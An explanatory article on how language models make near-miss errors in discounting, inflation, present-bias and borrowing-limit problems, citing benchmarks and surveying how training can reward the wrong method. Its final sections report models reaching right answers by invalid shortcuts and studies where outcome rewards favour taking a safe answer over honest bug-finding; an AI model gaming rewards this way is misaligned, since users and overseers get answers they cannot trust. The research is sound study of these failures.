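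Models can also get the final date wrong. In another of the March questions, about annuity payments starting at age 80, DeepSeek assumed that the payments would never end. For example, at a 5% discount rate and with the first payment a year away, 100 a year is worth 2,000 if it never ends and 772 if it lasts ten years.

*STEER-ME*, a set of microeconomics questions, includes some that ask how a household should spread its spending over several periods. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) found that in 36.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers to these questions, the model discounted two years of future income as if all of it came after one year.

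The effect of this error depends on the discount factor, which is 0.99 a year in the example. Suppose the household receives 100 in each of the two years. The correct value is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.99² = 197.01, and the mistaken one is 200 × 0.99 = 198, a difference of 0.5%. With a discount factor of 0.90, the values would be 171 and 180, a difference of 5.3%. The 36.2% figure is a share of the wrong answers only, and it comes from a 2024 model.

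### Conventions that nobody stated

Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026), in *VerifiQuant*, tested what happens when a question doesn't specify a convention. In one set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a financial question with four reference formulas and wrote a program to calculate the answer. It answered 96.8% of 250 well-posed questions correctly. They then took 20 questions and removed the words that specified a convention, such as whether payments come at the start or end of a period, or whether a rate is a percentage or a decimal. The set-up still returned a number for 95% of these questions.

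It did so for only 10% of the questions from which the researchers had removed a necessary figure. One likely reason is that a missing figure leaves a gap in the formula, while a missing date does not. A program can't calculate the value of an annuity without the payment, the rate and the number of years. If the date of the first payment is missing, the model can still get a result by placing that payment at the end of the year, without identifying this as an assumption.

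A prompt that listed the kinds of problem to look for, including open conventions, only reduced the 95% to 80%. Ko and colleagues designed these questions to have no single justified answer, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into the problem. With 20 questions of each kind, one answer changes the result by five points. Still, the high score on well-posed questions suggests that the model knew the formulas and could apply them when the convention was settled.

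A model given a complete set of rules may still fail to apply them. Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, wrote questions from real credit card agreements, which specify when interest starts and when a fee applies. They then examined 50 wrong answers from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, some of which had more than one fault. In 35 answers the model identified the right concept but used the wrong formula or contractual rule, and in 27 it missed a condition, such as a timing rule or a minimum fee. It made a numerical mistake in only seven and misunderstood the question in only four.

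By these counts, most errors occur in formulating the problem and choosing a method, after the model has understood what the user wants. Letting the model write a program instead of calculating in prose made little difference, which is consistent with this. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.2%, counting answers within 5% of the correct value as correct.

One of the substitutions was to use simple interest where the agreement required compound interest. Suppose a $1,000 debt grows by 2% a month for a year with no payments. Simple interest is 12 × $20 = $240. Compound interest, which is also charged on earlier interest, is $1,000 × (1.02¹² − 1) = $268.24. The $240 figure would be correct for a loan with simple interest.

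Models sometimes change a date given in the prompt. In *Should we implicitly trust AI with our optimization problems?* (May 2026), Korytko asked five models when an employee should exercise stock options over a four-year period. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro projected the share price over 3.5 years instead of four. For a starting price of $200 that falls 8.92% a year, this gives about $144 instead of $138, an overstatement of about 5%. Much larger errors hid this one, since all 15 answers overstated the final value of their own plan by at least a factor of two. Korytko scored the answers with a competing calculator from a company Korytko founded, but the wrong exponent is easy to verify without it.

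### Nominal and real amounts

A nominal amount is a number of dollars, while a real amount is what those dollars can buy at today's prices. A present-value calculation can use either, as long as the payments and the interest rate are both nominal or both real.

A pension pays $100 a year forever at today's prices, with the first payment in a year. Nominal interest is 5% and inflation is 2%, so the nominal payments are $102, $104.04, $106.12 and so on. A perpetual series that starts in a year and grows at a constant rate is worth its first payment divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. The pension is therefore worth 102 / (0.05 − 0.02) = $3,400.

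The same value follows from the real payments. Someone who saves 100 has 105 after a year, but prices have risen by 2%, so the money buys goods worth 105 / 1.02 = 102.94 at today's prices. The real interest rate is therefore 1.05 / 1.02 − 1, or exactly 1/34 (about 2.94%). A constant real payment of 100 is worth 100 / (1/34) = 3,400.

A solver who discounts the real payment at the nominal rate gets 100 / 0.05 = 2,000, which is 41% too low. That is the right value for a pension fixed at 100 dollars a year forever, which loses purchasing power each year. Discounting this fixed pension at the real rate is the opposite error and gives 3,400, which is 70% too high.

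A common shortcut is to find the real rate by subtraction, as 5% − 2% = 3%, which values the inflation-linked pension at 3,333 dollars, only 2% too low. That is also the exact value of a slightly different pension, which pays 100 dollars next year and rises with prices only after that. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the solver used the shortcut or misread when the increases begin.

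Subtracting inflation from the nominal return to get the real return causes larger errors at higher rates and over long periods. For example, with a nominal return of 12% and inflation of 4%, subtraction gives a real return of 8%, while the exact method gives 1.12 / 1.04 − 1 = 7.69%. Over thirty years, savings growing at 8% would end up about 9% larger than savings growing at 7.69%.

A model can also confuse nominal and real amounts when it isn't calculating anything. In response to an earlier version of Smith's loan question, Gemini wrote that inflation could make a ten-year loan at 1% "effectively more expensive" by eroding the purchasing power of future payments. As Mind Matters (2024) points out, that erosion helps the borrower, who repays a fixed number of dollars as each dollar becomes worth less. Gemini's statement would have been correct for the lender, who receives the payments.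 In the car-loan example, with inflation at 2%, the last payment of $110.37 would cost the borrower only about $74 at today's prices.

### Present bias and ordinary discounting

Economists also discount future satisfaction, and a language model can change the problem by misinterpreting a discount weight. An ordinary discount factor compounds with each period of waiting. Present bias instead gives extra weight to whichever period is the present, so a person's plans change as time passes.

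A small example shows the difference. Someone has 100 units of food to eat over three periods, and stored food neither grows nor spoils. The satisfaction from eating c units in a period is the natural logarithm of c. The present period has a weight of 1, and every later period has a weight of 0.5.

With logarithmic satisfaction, a little more food in a period raises the total by w/c per unit, where w is the period's weight and c is the amount eaten in it. The best plan makes w/c equal in all periods, because otherwise moving some food from one period to another would raise the total. The amounts eaten are therefore proportional to the weights.

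At the start, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The first period gets 100 × 1/2 = 50 units, and the other two get 100 × 0.5/2 = 25 each. The person would lock in this plan if they could.

If it is not, the person reconsiders in the second period, with 50 units left. That period is now the present, so its weight is 1, while the third period's weight is still 0.5. The person therefore eats 50 units in the first period, 50 × 1/1.5 = 33.3 in the second and 16.7 in the third.

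A person who foresees this change still eats 50 units first. If R units remain after the first period, the person knows they will later be split into 2R/3 and R/3. Seen from the start, these amounts are worth 0.5 log(2R/3) + 0.5 log(R/3), which is log R plus a constant. The person therefore chooses c₁, the amount eaten first, to maximise log c₁ + log R, which means eating 50 units and leaving 50. With a different measure of satisfaction, a person who foresaw the change might choose differently from one who didn't.

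A model that treats 0.5 as an ordinary discount factor uses the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because the third period is two steps away. The weights add up to 1.75, so the amounts are 100/1.75 = 57.1, 50/1.75 = 28.6 and 25/1.75 = 14.3. A person with these weights would keep to the plan in the second period, dividing the remaining 42.9 units two to one.

| Problem | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
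|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, plan locked in at the start | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Present bias, no way to commit | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Ordinary discount factor of 0.5 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 100 |

All three plans use up the food, so checking the total would not show which problem the model solved. Checking the first period would catch the use of an ordinary discount factor, but would not distinguish between the two present-biased plans. If a user asks what a person who cannot commit will eat, answering 50, 25, 25 is a near-miss error. The algebra is correct, but the answer describes what the person intends at the start.

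*Artificial Finance* (2025) inferred present bias and ordinary discounting separately from seven models' own choices about money. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, made choices that implied an ordinary discount factor above 1, as if a benefit were worth more for coming later. Gemini's choices implied extra weight on the future instead of the present. The choices imply odd preferences, but they don't show that these models would confuse the two kinds of discounting in a problem that defines both.

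### How errors grow with the horizon

Some timing errors produce the same percentage error however distant the payments are, while others compound. If a model places every payment a year too early when the discount rate is 5%, it divides each payment by 1.05 one time too few. Each present value and their sum are therefore 5% too high, whether the payments last two years or fifty.

The error from a wrong discount rate compounds because the rate is applied once for every year until the sum is due. Using 4% instead of 5% multiplies the present value of a sum due in n years by (1.05/1.04)ⁿ. For 1,000 due in thirty years, the value rises from 231 to 308, or by 33%. Discounting a real sum at the nominal rate also produces an error that compounds. With inflation at 2%, the result is the correct value divided by 1.02ⁿ.

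| Error in valuing a single sum | Due in 1 year | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated one year too early, at 5% | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Discounted at 4% instead of 5% | +1% | +10% | +33% |
| Real sum discounted at the nominal rate, with 2% inflation | −2% | −18% | −45% |

Using the wrong discount rate causes a smaller error than using the wrong date when a sum is due in less than about five years, and a larger error after that. A test made up of one- and two-year problems would therefore make the effect of a wrong rate look almost negligible.

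For a series of payments, the percentage error in the total present value is an average of the errors on the individual payments, which are larger for later payments. Discounting at 4% instead of 5% overstates the last of twenty yearly payments of 1,000 by 21%, but it raises the total by only 9%, from 12,462 to 13,590. If the payments never end, the total rises by 25%, from 20,000 to 25,000.

Moving all payments to the final date, as in the valuation of the dollar machine, combines both effects because the earliest payments move the furthest. At an 11% discount rate, the error undervalues a two-year series by about 5%, a ten-year series by 40% and a thirty-year series by 85%.

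A small error can change a decision that a larger one would not. In the car-loan example, raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% lowers the value of the twenty-year payments by about 8%, but the twenty-year loan remains much cheaper. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.4% raises their value by only about 1%, but makes the one-year loan the better choice.

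## Using a familiar solution method where it does not apply

A model can give every payment the right date and still choose the wrong method. Typically, the problem is worded like a well-known type, and the model uses the standard technique for that type without checking a condition the technique depends on.

In one school problem, Steve has four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants to cut them into 1-metre planks. Dividing the total length by 1 gives 10, but each plank yields only two, so the answer is 8. If he were pouring four 2.5-litre containers of water into one-litre bottles, 10 would be right. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) discuss this example in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* and report tests of five OpenAI models on 287 word problems. The most recent models solved the standard problems almost perfectly but still had weaknesses on problems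 where the real-world setting affected the answer or made no sense. Children make similar mistakes. In a 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated a ship's captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board.

### A household that cannot borrow

A household earns 40 in the first year, 100 in the second and 40 in the third. It has no savings, earns no interest and cares equally about all three years. Within a year, each extra unit of spending adds less satisfaction than the one before. How should the household spread its spending?

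The textbook method uses the same condition as the earlier food example, that no shift between periods can improve the best plan. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Without interest or discounting, it requires equal spending in every year. Total income is 180, so the household spends 60 a year. It borrows 20 in the first year, repays the loan in the second and saves 20 for the third.

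Now suppose the household can't borrow. It can spend at most 40 in the first year, and it should spend all 40. If it spent less, it would have more than 140 for the other two years, or over 70 a year, and would gain by spending more in the first. Spending 40 leaves 140, which it should split equally between the second and third years by saving 30 of the 100 it earns in the second. The answer is therefore 40, 70, 70.

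The borrowing limit changes the Euler equation only between the first two years. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of spending is worth 1/40 in the first year and 1/70 in the second, so the household would like to borrow to spend more in the first year but can't. Between the second and third years it can save, and the usual rule of equal spending holds.

A solver who notices the limit can still get the wrong answer. Starting from 60 a year, the solver cuts only the first year to 40, which gives 40, 60, 60. Spending 60 in each later year left room to repay a loan of 20, but this household has no loan, so it ends with 20 unspent. The plan would be correct if the household earned 80 in the second year, or if it wanted to leave 20 to its children.

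| Plan | Spending | Savings after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing allowed | 60, 60, 60 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| No borrowing | 40, 70, 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| First year capped, the rest unchanged | 40, 60, 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Whether the textbook plan works depends on the order of the incomes. If the household earned 100, 40 and 40, it could spend 60 a year without a loan, so the borrowing limit would make no difference.

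Over longer periods the limit can matter more than once. Suppose the household also earns 120 in a fourth year and 100 in a fifth. If it spent 40 in the first year and spread the remaining income evenly, it would spend 90 a year, but would be 40 in debt by the end of the third year. A rule that works is to calculate the average income from the start of the current year to the end of each year, and to spend the lowest of these averages every year until the end of the period it covers. The calculation then starts again from the following year.

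Starting from the first year, the averages are 40, 70, 60, 75 and 80, so the household spends 40 for one year. Starting from the second, they are 100, 70, 86.7 and 90, so it spends 70 a year for two years. Starting from the fourth, they are 120 and 110, so it spends 110 a year for two years. The full plan is to spend 40, 70, 70, 110 and 110.

### Four chatbots and a lifetime spending plan

In *Why AI Can't Get Real Financial Planning Right*, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff reports giving four chatbots a much more detailed problem of this kind. A New Jersey couple, aged 46 and 36, have three young children, a large mortgage and different career plans. The chatbots had to find how much the couple could spend each year, beyond taxes, housing and other fixed costs, to have the highest steady living standard without ever going into debt. Kotlikoff assumed constant investment returns and inflation,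 and says the problem has only one correct answer. The reference figures come from MaxiFi, a planning program his company sells.

| Answer, in today's dollars | First year (2026) | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxiFi (reference) | $63,382 | $101,326 |
| ChatGPT | about $52,000 (18% too low) | the same amount every year (49% too low) |
| Claude | $53,546 (16% too low) | 36% too high |
| Gemini | at most about $65,000 (3% too high) | $64,800 to $80,000 (21% to 36% too low) |
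| Perplexity | about $95,000 (50% too high) | not reported |

According to Kotlikoff, the borrowing limit constrains this couple in six separate sets of years, so their best plan rises in steps, as in the five-year example. Gemini's answer resembles the 40, 60, 60 plan. It listed the ban on debt as the biggest hurdle, and its first-year figure was close, but its later figure was too low. Perplexity's first-year figure is what a plan that ignores the limit might produce. The figures alone don't show how either model reached its answer, because mistakes about taxes or benefits could produce similar numbers.

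The test has obvious weaknesses. Kotlikoff sells the software that supplied the reference answer, although he says its reports let users verify it. He doesn't name the model versions he tested. He also tested only one household, which he compares to finding *E. coli* in a single ounce of beef. A single case may justify a warning to consumers, but it can't show how often chatbots fail or whether newer ones would.

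The chatbots' first-year figures range from $52,000 to $95,000. If the problem has a single correct answer, they can't all be close to it, whether or not MaxiFi's answer is right. A couple who consulted only one chatbot would not have seen the disagreement.

Kotlikoff also argues that AI will probably never solve such problems, partly because models lack his company's unpublished algorithms. But any sound method should reach the one correct answer. He writes that finding the steps by trial and error would take more calculations than there are atoms in the universe, but when incomes are fixed, the lowest-average rule needs at most about 2,000 averages for a 64-year plan. Taxes that depend on the plan make the couple's problem much harder, but his test doesn't show that a model able to write and run its own program would fail.

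### Familiar formulas in microeconomics

Raman and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They tested 27 models released up to 2024 on STEER-ME, and they also use the term "near-miss". Besides discounting two years' income as one sum, models often used an Euler equation that was too simple for the household in the question.

The household's satisfaction function had a curvature parameter, γ, which measures how strongly the household dislikes uneven spending. With an interest rate r and no discounting, its spending should grow by a factor of (1 + r)^(1/γ) a year. If r is 10% and γ is 2, the factor is √1.10, or growth of 4.9%. Leaving out the exponent gives 10%, which would be right for logarithmic satisfaction, where γ is 1. The researchers counted formulas that ignored the curvature in 42.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 11.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, apparently out of wrong answers only.

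Models also confused two kinds of demand. Marshallian demand is what people buy to get the most satisfaction from a fixed budget, while Hicksian demand is the cheapest set of purchases that gives a fixed level of satisfaction. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals the number of coffees times the number of cakes. Coffees cost 1, cakes cost 4, and the budget is 80. The best choice is 40 coffees and 10 cakes, which gives a satisfaction of 400. This is also the cheapest way to reach 400, so both methods give the same answer.

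If the price of cakes falls to 1, Marshallian and Hicksian demand no longer match. Marshallian demand is 40 of each good, which is what the person would buy with the same budget of 80. Hicksian demand is 20 of each, the cheapest way to keep satisfaction at 400, for a total of 40. On questions asking for Hicksian demand, 51.2% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 48.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gave the Marshallian result.

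The shares were lower for the smaller GPT-4o mini (23.4%) and Claude 3 Haiku (15.2%), but these models may not have chosen the right method more often. Raman and colleagues could recognise the substitution only when a model reached the correct Marshallian answer, so they would not have counted cases where a weaker model chose the same wrong method and then made an arithmetic mistake.

The reasoning model o1-preview was the most accurate on the 13 topics it attempted. The researchers counted these substitutions on questions without answer options and did not run o1-preview on those questions, so the shares above are little evidence of how often reasoning models make them. Answer options can also hide a bad choice of method. On profit-maximisation questions, models often put each option into the formula and picked the best result. When they had to produce their own number, no model got more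 than 10% right.

### Competition problems with a changed condition

A more direct test is to take a problem that models can solve and change it slightly so that the usual method fails. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition questions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. The original method still works for one version but not for the other, and both have new answers.

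| Accuracy | Original | Altered, same method works | Altered, new method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse when the problem needed a new method, but those problems are also harder. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of reusing a familiar method, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to problems that a model had solved in an easier version. They estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from keeping an old assumption or technique. These figures are rough because the sample was so small.

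In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three of them are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the presenters are chosen in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, so each of the 10 consecutive groups has 2 valid orders. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices in total, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

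Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that all three had to sit together, but then gave the old answer of 1/12, leaving out the condition about who sits in the middle. In 20 trials it solved the problem half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. It could therefore use the correct method, but didn't do so reliably.

The researchers also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. For large proprietary models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the errors on the problems that needed a new method. It also introduced errors on problems that the models had previously solved, and these new errors equaled 18% to 40% of the original number of errors. For most models, the net gain was less than five percentage points. This experiment gives stronger evidence of misapplied methods than the overall drop in accuracy does, because the researchers added the example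 without changing the altered problems.

These results are from February 2025. Models have since come close to perfect scores on ordinary MATH problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), with 96.4%. But o1-mini had already scored 94.3% on the original problems in MATH-Perturb and lost 16 points on the harder alterations, so a high score on ordinary problems doesn't show that a model can handle altered ones.

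### Altered puzzles

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of added difficulty by using simpler questions. It introduces RoR-Bench, which includes 158 pairs of mostly elementary text problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

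On average, accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.5% to 22.7%. Models did especially badly on the 32 altered problems with no solution. None of the nine models in the main comparison recognised more than 15% of these as unsolvable. Adding a warning and an example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%.

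Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different answers. Leading models solved nearly all the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Models sometimes failed by recalling the original puzzle's solution, but they also made other mistakes, such as overcomplicating easy questions. Telling five smaller open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions raised their scores by only 5 to 10 points.

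Results from the two benchmarks differ on whether long working helps. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. On RoR-Bench, reasoning models did better on the original problems but had no clear advantage on the altered ones. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with long working and 26.8% without it.

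### Results from 2026

The closest newer test uses riddles. One asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. They gave 30 pairs of original and altered riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

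On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, with 91% accuracy across both types. Every other model looked for a trick on more than a third of the altered riddles. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what some of them can do.

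A widely discussed question from 2026 is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Models often apply the usual advice about short distances and recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 tasks with a similar obstacle. One example is refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A reply passed if it identified the obstacle and did not then give a plan.

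Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14.4%. Wu and colleagues selected wordings that had caused a strong model to fail, so these results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. GPT-5.5 missed the obstacle on 32.4% of the tasks, and on another 21.7% it identified the obstacle but still did what the prompt asked.

In a more extreme example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), the organisers changed a competition mathematics problem so that it had no solution, and Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. They present this to illustrate an alteration that disrupts a model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would drop on a typical problem.

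Some models from 2026 therefore still use familiar methods where they don't apply, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that models can avoid this error. The latest of these tests appeared in July 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

### Could the changes look like misprints?

Some altered problems may look like the writer's mistakes. Hardly anyone would seriously ask when two cars driving away from each other will meet. A competent reader might assume that the writer meant "towards", which would make 2.3 hours the answer to the intended problem. A careful reply would still mention the correction.

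Yan and colleagues tested this explanation with a prompt stating that the problems were correct and instructing models to follow the literal wording. The prompt raised the average score on altered problems by only about five points. The largest improvement was o1's, from 29.9% to 41.0%. The prompt also made some models interpret ordinary language too strictly. For example, they gave no answer on whether a game was fair because the problem did not define fairness. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

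The small improvement suggests that only a minor part of the failures came from models deliberately correcting what they took to be misprints. The models may have ignored the warning as well as the changed condition, but that would also be a failure to follow the user's request.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 people, who solved 80.5% of the altered versions and 50.5% of the originals, the reverse of the models' pattern. Most people evidently took the altered questions at face value. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and those people might have been more likely to suspect a misprint. The models' training data probably included many of the originals, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

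Some variants are so contrived that a model that gets them wrong has not necessarily failed at anything useful. In a classic riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the water is frozen. A variant in *PHANTOM RECALL* takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the intended explanation seems to be that the dog is bald.

The objection has little force against *MATH-Perturb* or the borrowing example. People often give presentations in a fixed order, and many households can't borrow against future income, so a competent reader has no reason to think either condition is a mistake.

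### Why models use the familiar method

A model might miss a condition because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they asked about the underlying fact without the original task, models could often supply it. But they ran this check on replies in which the model had recognised the obstacle and carried on, so it is weaker evidence about replies that never mentioned the obstacle.

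*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared trips to a car wash and a coffee shop at various distances. Distance should affect whether someone walks or drives for coffee, but not whether they drive to the car wash, since the car has to be there. The study measured how much more likely each of seven models was to answer "walk" than "drive". In every model, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car made driving more likely across the range of distances, but a short distance could still outweigh it. At 100 metres, six models preferred walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving. The models had to answer immediately, so they might have done better with time to reason.

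Having a model state the goal first can change its answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with no other instructions, and it recommended walking every time. When the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before answering, it recommended driving in 85% of trials. This suggests that the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it, although the experiment used only one question. The improvement may also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, but at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt.

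Familiarity with the original problem seems to contribute to these errors. Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general lack of ability would lower both scores, so the pattern suggests that the memorised solution interfered with solving the altered version.

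Sentence patterns can have a similar effect. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, using a different grammatical pattern for each area. The largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time when the wording matched its training, and still did so 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" But when they put the same facts into another area's pattern, accuracy fell to 40%. The model had learned to rely on the form of the sentence, sometimes instead of its meaning.

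Models often gave the expected answer to some questions with reversed meanings, but with random words the three instruction-trained models did so only 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe's claim in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often did so even with complete nonsense is therefore too broad. The effect also varied among models without instruction training. On a task that asks whether a message is positive or negative, using a pattern from another area lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 33%.

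The experiments show that a model can learn to associate a way of phrasing a question with a type of answer. They did not involve mathematics, and the researchers left reasoning models for later work. No one has tested whether the phrasing of a textbook savings problem can trigger the 60, 60, 60 plan in the same way.

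## How training can reward the wrong problem

A language model's training has two main stages, and either could encourage near-miss errors. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Perhaps neither stage encourages these errors, and models make them because they can't solve the intended problem.

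### Pretraining and common problem types

Suppose 95 of every 100 savings problems in the training text let the household borrow and the other five do not. A model that always continues with the textbook method, which assumes the household can borrow, will predict the method correctly 95% of the time. Learning to notice the borrowing limit can therefore raise its accuracy by only five percentage points. If the two types were equally common, it could raise accuracy by 50 points. Pretraining therefore favours noticing the limit, but only weakly.

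This explanation fits the altered riddles in the previous section, which models were more likely to get wrong if they had memorised the original. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report something similar in mathematics in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied cases where a small Qwen model reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. Some solutions contained "Miracle Steps", jumps to the correct result without a derivation. When the model had to answer the problems with Miracle Steps without showing any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely cause, since the problems were hard for the model and the answers too varied to guess.

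Both results suggest that models can use memorised material in place of reasoning, but neither compares common problem types with their exceptions, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. A direct test would count how often the common types and their exceptions appear in the training text and check whether models get the rarer exceptions wrong more often.

### Paying for the final answer

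Reinforcement learning on math problems often scores each attempt with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a stored one. In a widely used version, the model attempts the same question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

In the earlier food example, a present-biased person has 100 units of food and no way to commit to a plan. If the question asks only how much the person eats in the first period, the stored answer is 50, and the model can reach that number in several ways.

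| Solution | Amounts in the three periods | Answer given | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended problem, no way to commit | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 50 | Full |
| Plan locked in at the start | 50, 25, 25 | 50 | Full |
| Ordinary discount factor | 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 | 57.1 | None |
| Guess that half is eaten first | Not calculated | 50 | Full |

If the question asked about the second period instead, the locked-in plan would earn no reward. So the choice of question determines which substitutions the reward can discourage.

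Mang and colleagues found similar coincidences in real solutions. In one example, the task asks for the triangle with the largest area. The model assumes without proof that the triangle is equilateral, and the largest one happens to be equilateral. Unproved assumptions and neglected conditions accounted for 52 of the 131 flaws they classified.

Whether training favours a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut works. Suppose the shortcut gives the stored answer on a fraction q of the training questions, and careful solving succeeds on each question with probability s. The shortcut earns more reward on average when q is greater than s.

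Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions about households that can't borrow, and each correct answer earns one point. In 70 of them, income arrives early enough that the borrowing limit makes no difference, so the textbook plan, which ignores the limit, is correct. Using that plan every time earns 70 points. If accounting for the limit takes longer algebra and the model gets it right only half the time, it earns 50, so training favours ignoring the limit. Training would favour accounting for the limit if the model improved enough to get it right 80% of the time.

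A model that could detect when the limit matters would use the textbook plan on 70 questions and careful solving on the other 30. Even before it got better at careful solving, it would score 70 + 15 = 85 points instead of 70. An outcome reward can therefore encourage a model to check whether the limit matters, but only if the model is able to.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, under simplifying assumptions, an outcome reward makes sound reasoning more likely if sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If unsound reasoning reaches it more often, the same formula implies that the reward makes sound reasoning less likely. They also compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after this kind of training, using another model to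 judge the reasoning. For every number of attempts up to 1,024, the trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Sound reasoning is therefore probably rewarded more often than unsound reasoning on typical competition problems, but it may not be on a question where a slightly different problem has the same answer.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a related condition by training small models. In one task, the model had to say whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward b, even when the program had a bug. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also supplied an input and a checker confirmed that the program failed on it. On buggy programs, looking for bugs earns more on average than answering "correct" when p × r is greater than b, where p is the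 probability that the program fails on the model's input. One model had p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r would need to exceed 1.36.

Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with p × r above b ended with the model almost always taking the safe reward. Some runs with p × r slightly below b also avoided this outcome, because the model's success rate rose before safe answers replaced honest attempts. Comparing q with s is therefore only a starting point, since s changes during training.

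### Right answers by invalid methods

The guess in the table's last row is an example of what Ren, Zhai and colleagues call solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026). A solution is hacked if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with an invalid shortcut, such as a guess, a half-remembered formula or a search that stops at the first answer that fits.

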